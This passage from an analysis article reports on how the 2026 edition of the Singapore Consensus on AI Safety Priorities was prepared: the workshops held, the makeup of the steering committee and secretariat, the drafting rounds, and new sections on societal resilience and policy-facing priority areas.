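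This time, people outside the drafting committee took part in the preparation. Concordia AI, a Beijing-based organisation that works on AI safety, ran a discussion workshop in Singapore with Safe AI Forum and the Singapore AI Safety Hub, supported by IMDA. In their invitation, *Singapore Consensus on AI Safety Priorities*, the organisers asked what was working in the first edition, what was missing and what needed to change. People did not need to know the document to attend, and 38 had signed up.

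A second workshop was for the companies. AI Safety Connect's *Frontier Labs AI Safety Workshop* describes a closed-door afternoon, which IMDA co-hosted, for experts from "eastern and western" AI laboratories and universities. The listing records 52 attendees. The hosts called the workshop a preparatory step for version two of the Singapore Consensus, though only 45 minutes of the agenda dealt directly with that version. The rest was about how companies could communicate with one another and about testing their safety thresholds.

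The workshop may have helped bring in the 2026 contributors from Alibaba, ByteDance and Huawei, but the new steering committee may also have helped. Besides Xue Lan and Zhang Ya-Qin, the committee included Andrew Yao of the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute, Zhou Bowen of the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Brian Tse of Concordia AI. Five of its 14 members came from Chinese organisations, compared with two of eight the year before.

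The published list also names the seven members of the secretariat, which did the administrative work. Four came from IMDA, two from Concordia AI and one from Tegmark's Future of Life Institute. Two of the seven were also writing coordinators. The two nonprofits had people on the steering committee, among the writers and in the secretariat, so they had more opportunities to influence the document than any company did. Both work to reduce the risks of advanced AI, which is relevant when weighing how urgently the new edition describes those risks.

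The drafting method changed less than the organisation. Bengio and colleagues again drew on the International AI Safety Report and other research agendas, sent the text to all participants and revised it over several rounds. They again mention no vote. They list the steering committee among the draft's recipients, whereas in 2025 the planning committee had designed the draft. The lead writers, Casper, Mindermann and Oskar Galeev of Concordia AI, probably produced the first version.

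The participants also had more to discuss. The new edition makes societal resilience, which means preparing for failures and misuse that nobody prevents, a fourth research area instead of part of control. A companion report, with input from the companies that build AI agents, sets out ten principles for managing the agents' risks. Policy research remains out of scope, but a new opening section sorts the technical priorities into seven areas that officials would recognise, such as child safety and cyber misuse. This makes the document easier for a ministry to use and partly answers Teo's 2025 complaint that research often fails to reach policymakers.

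In her speech, Teo welcomed "offers of funding" for research projects that the exchange would prioritise, but did not name the funders or the amounts. She also said the UN Development Programme was working with IMDA and the Singapore AI Safety Hub to connect the discussions to the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance.
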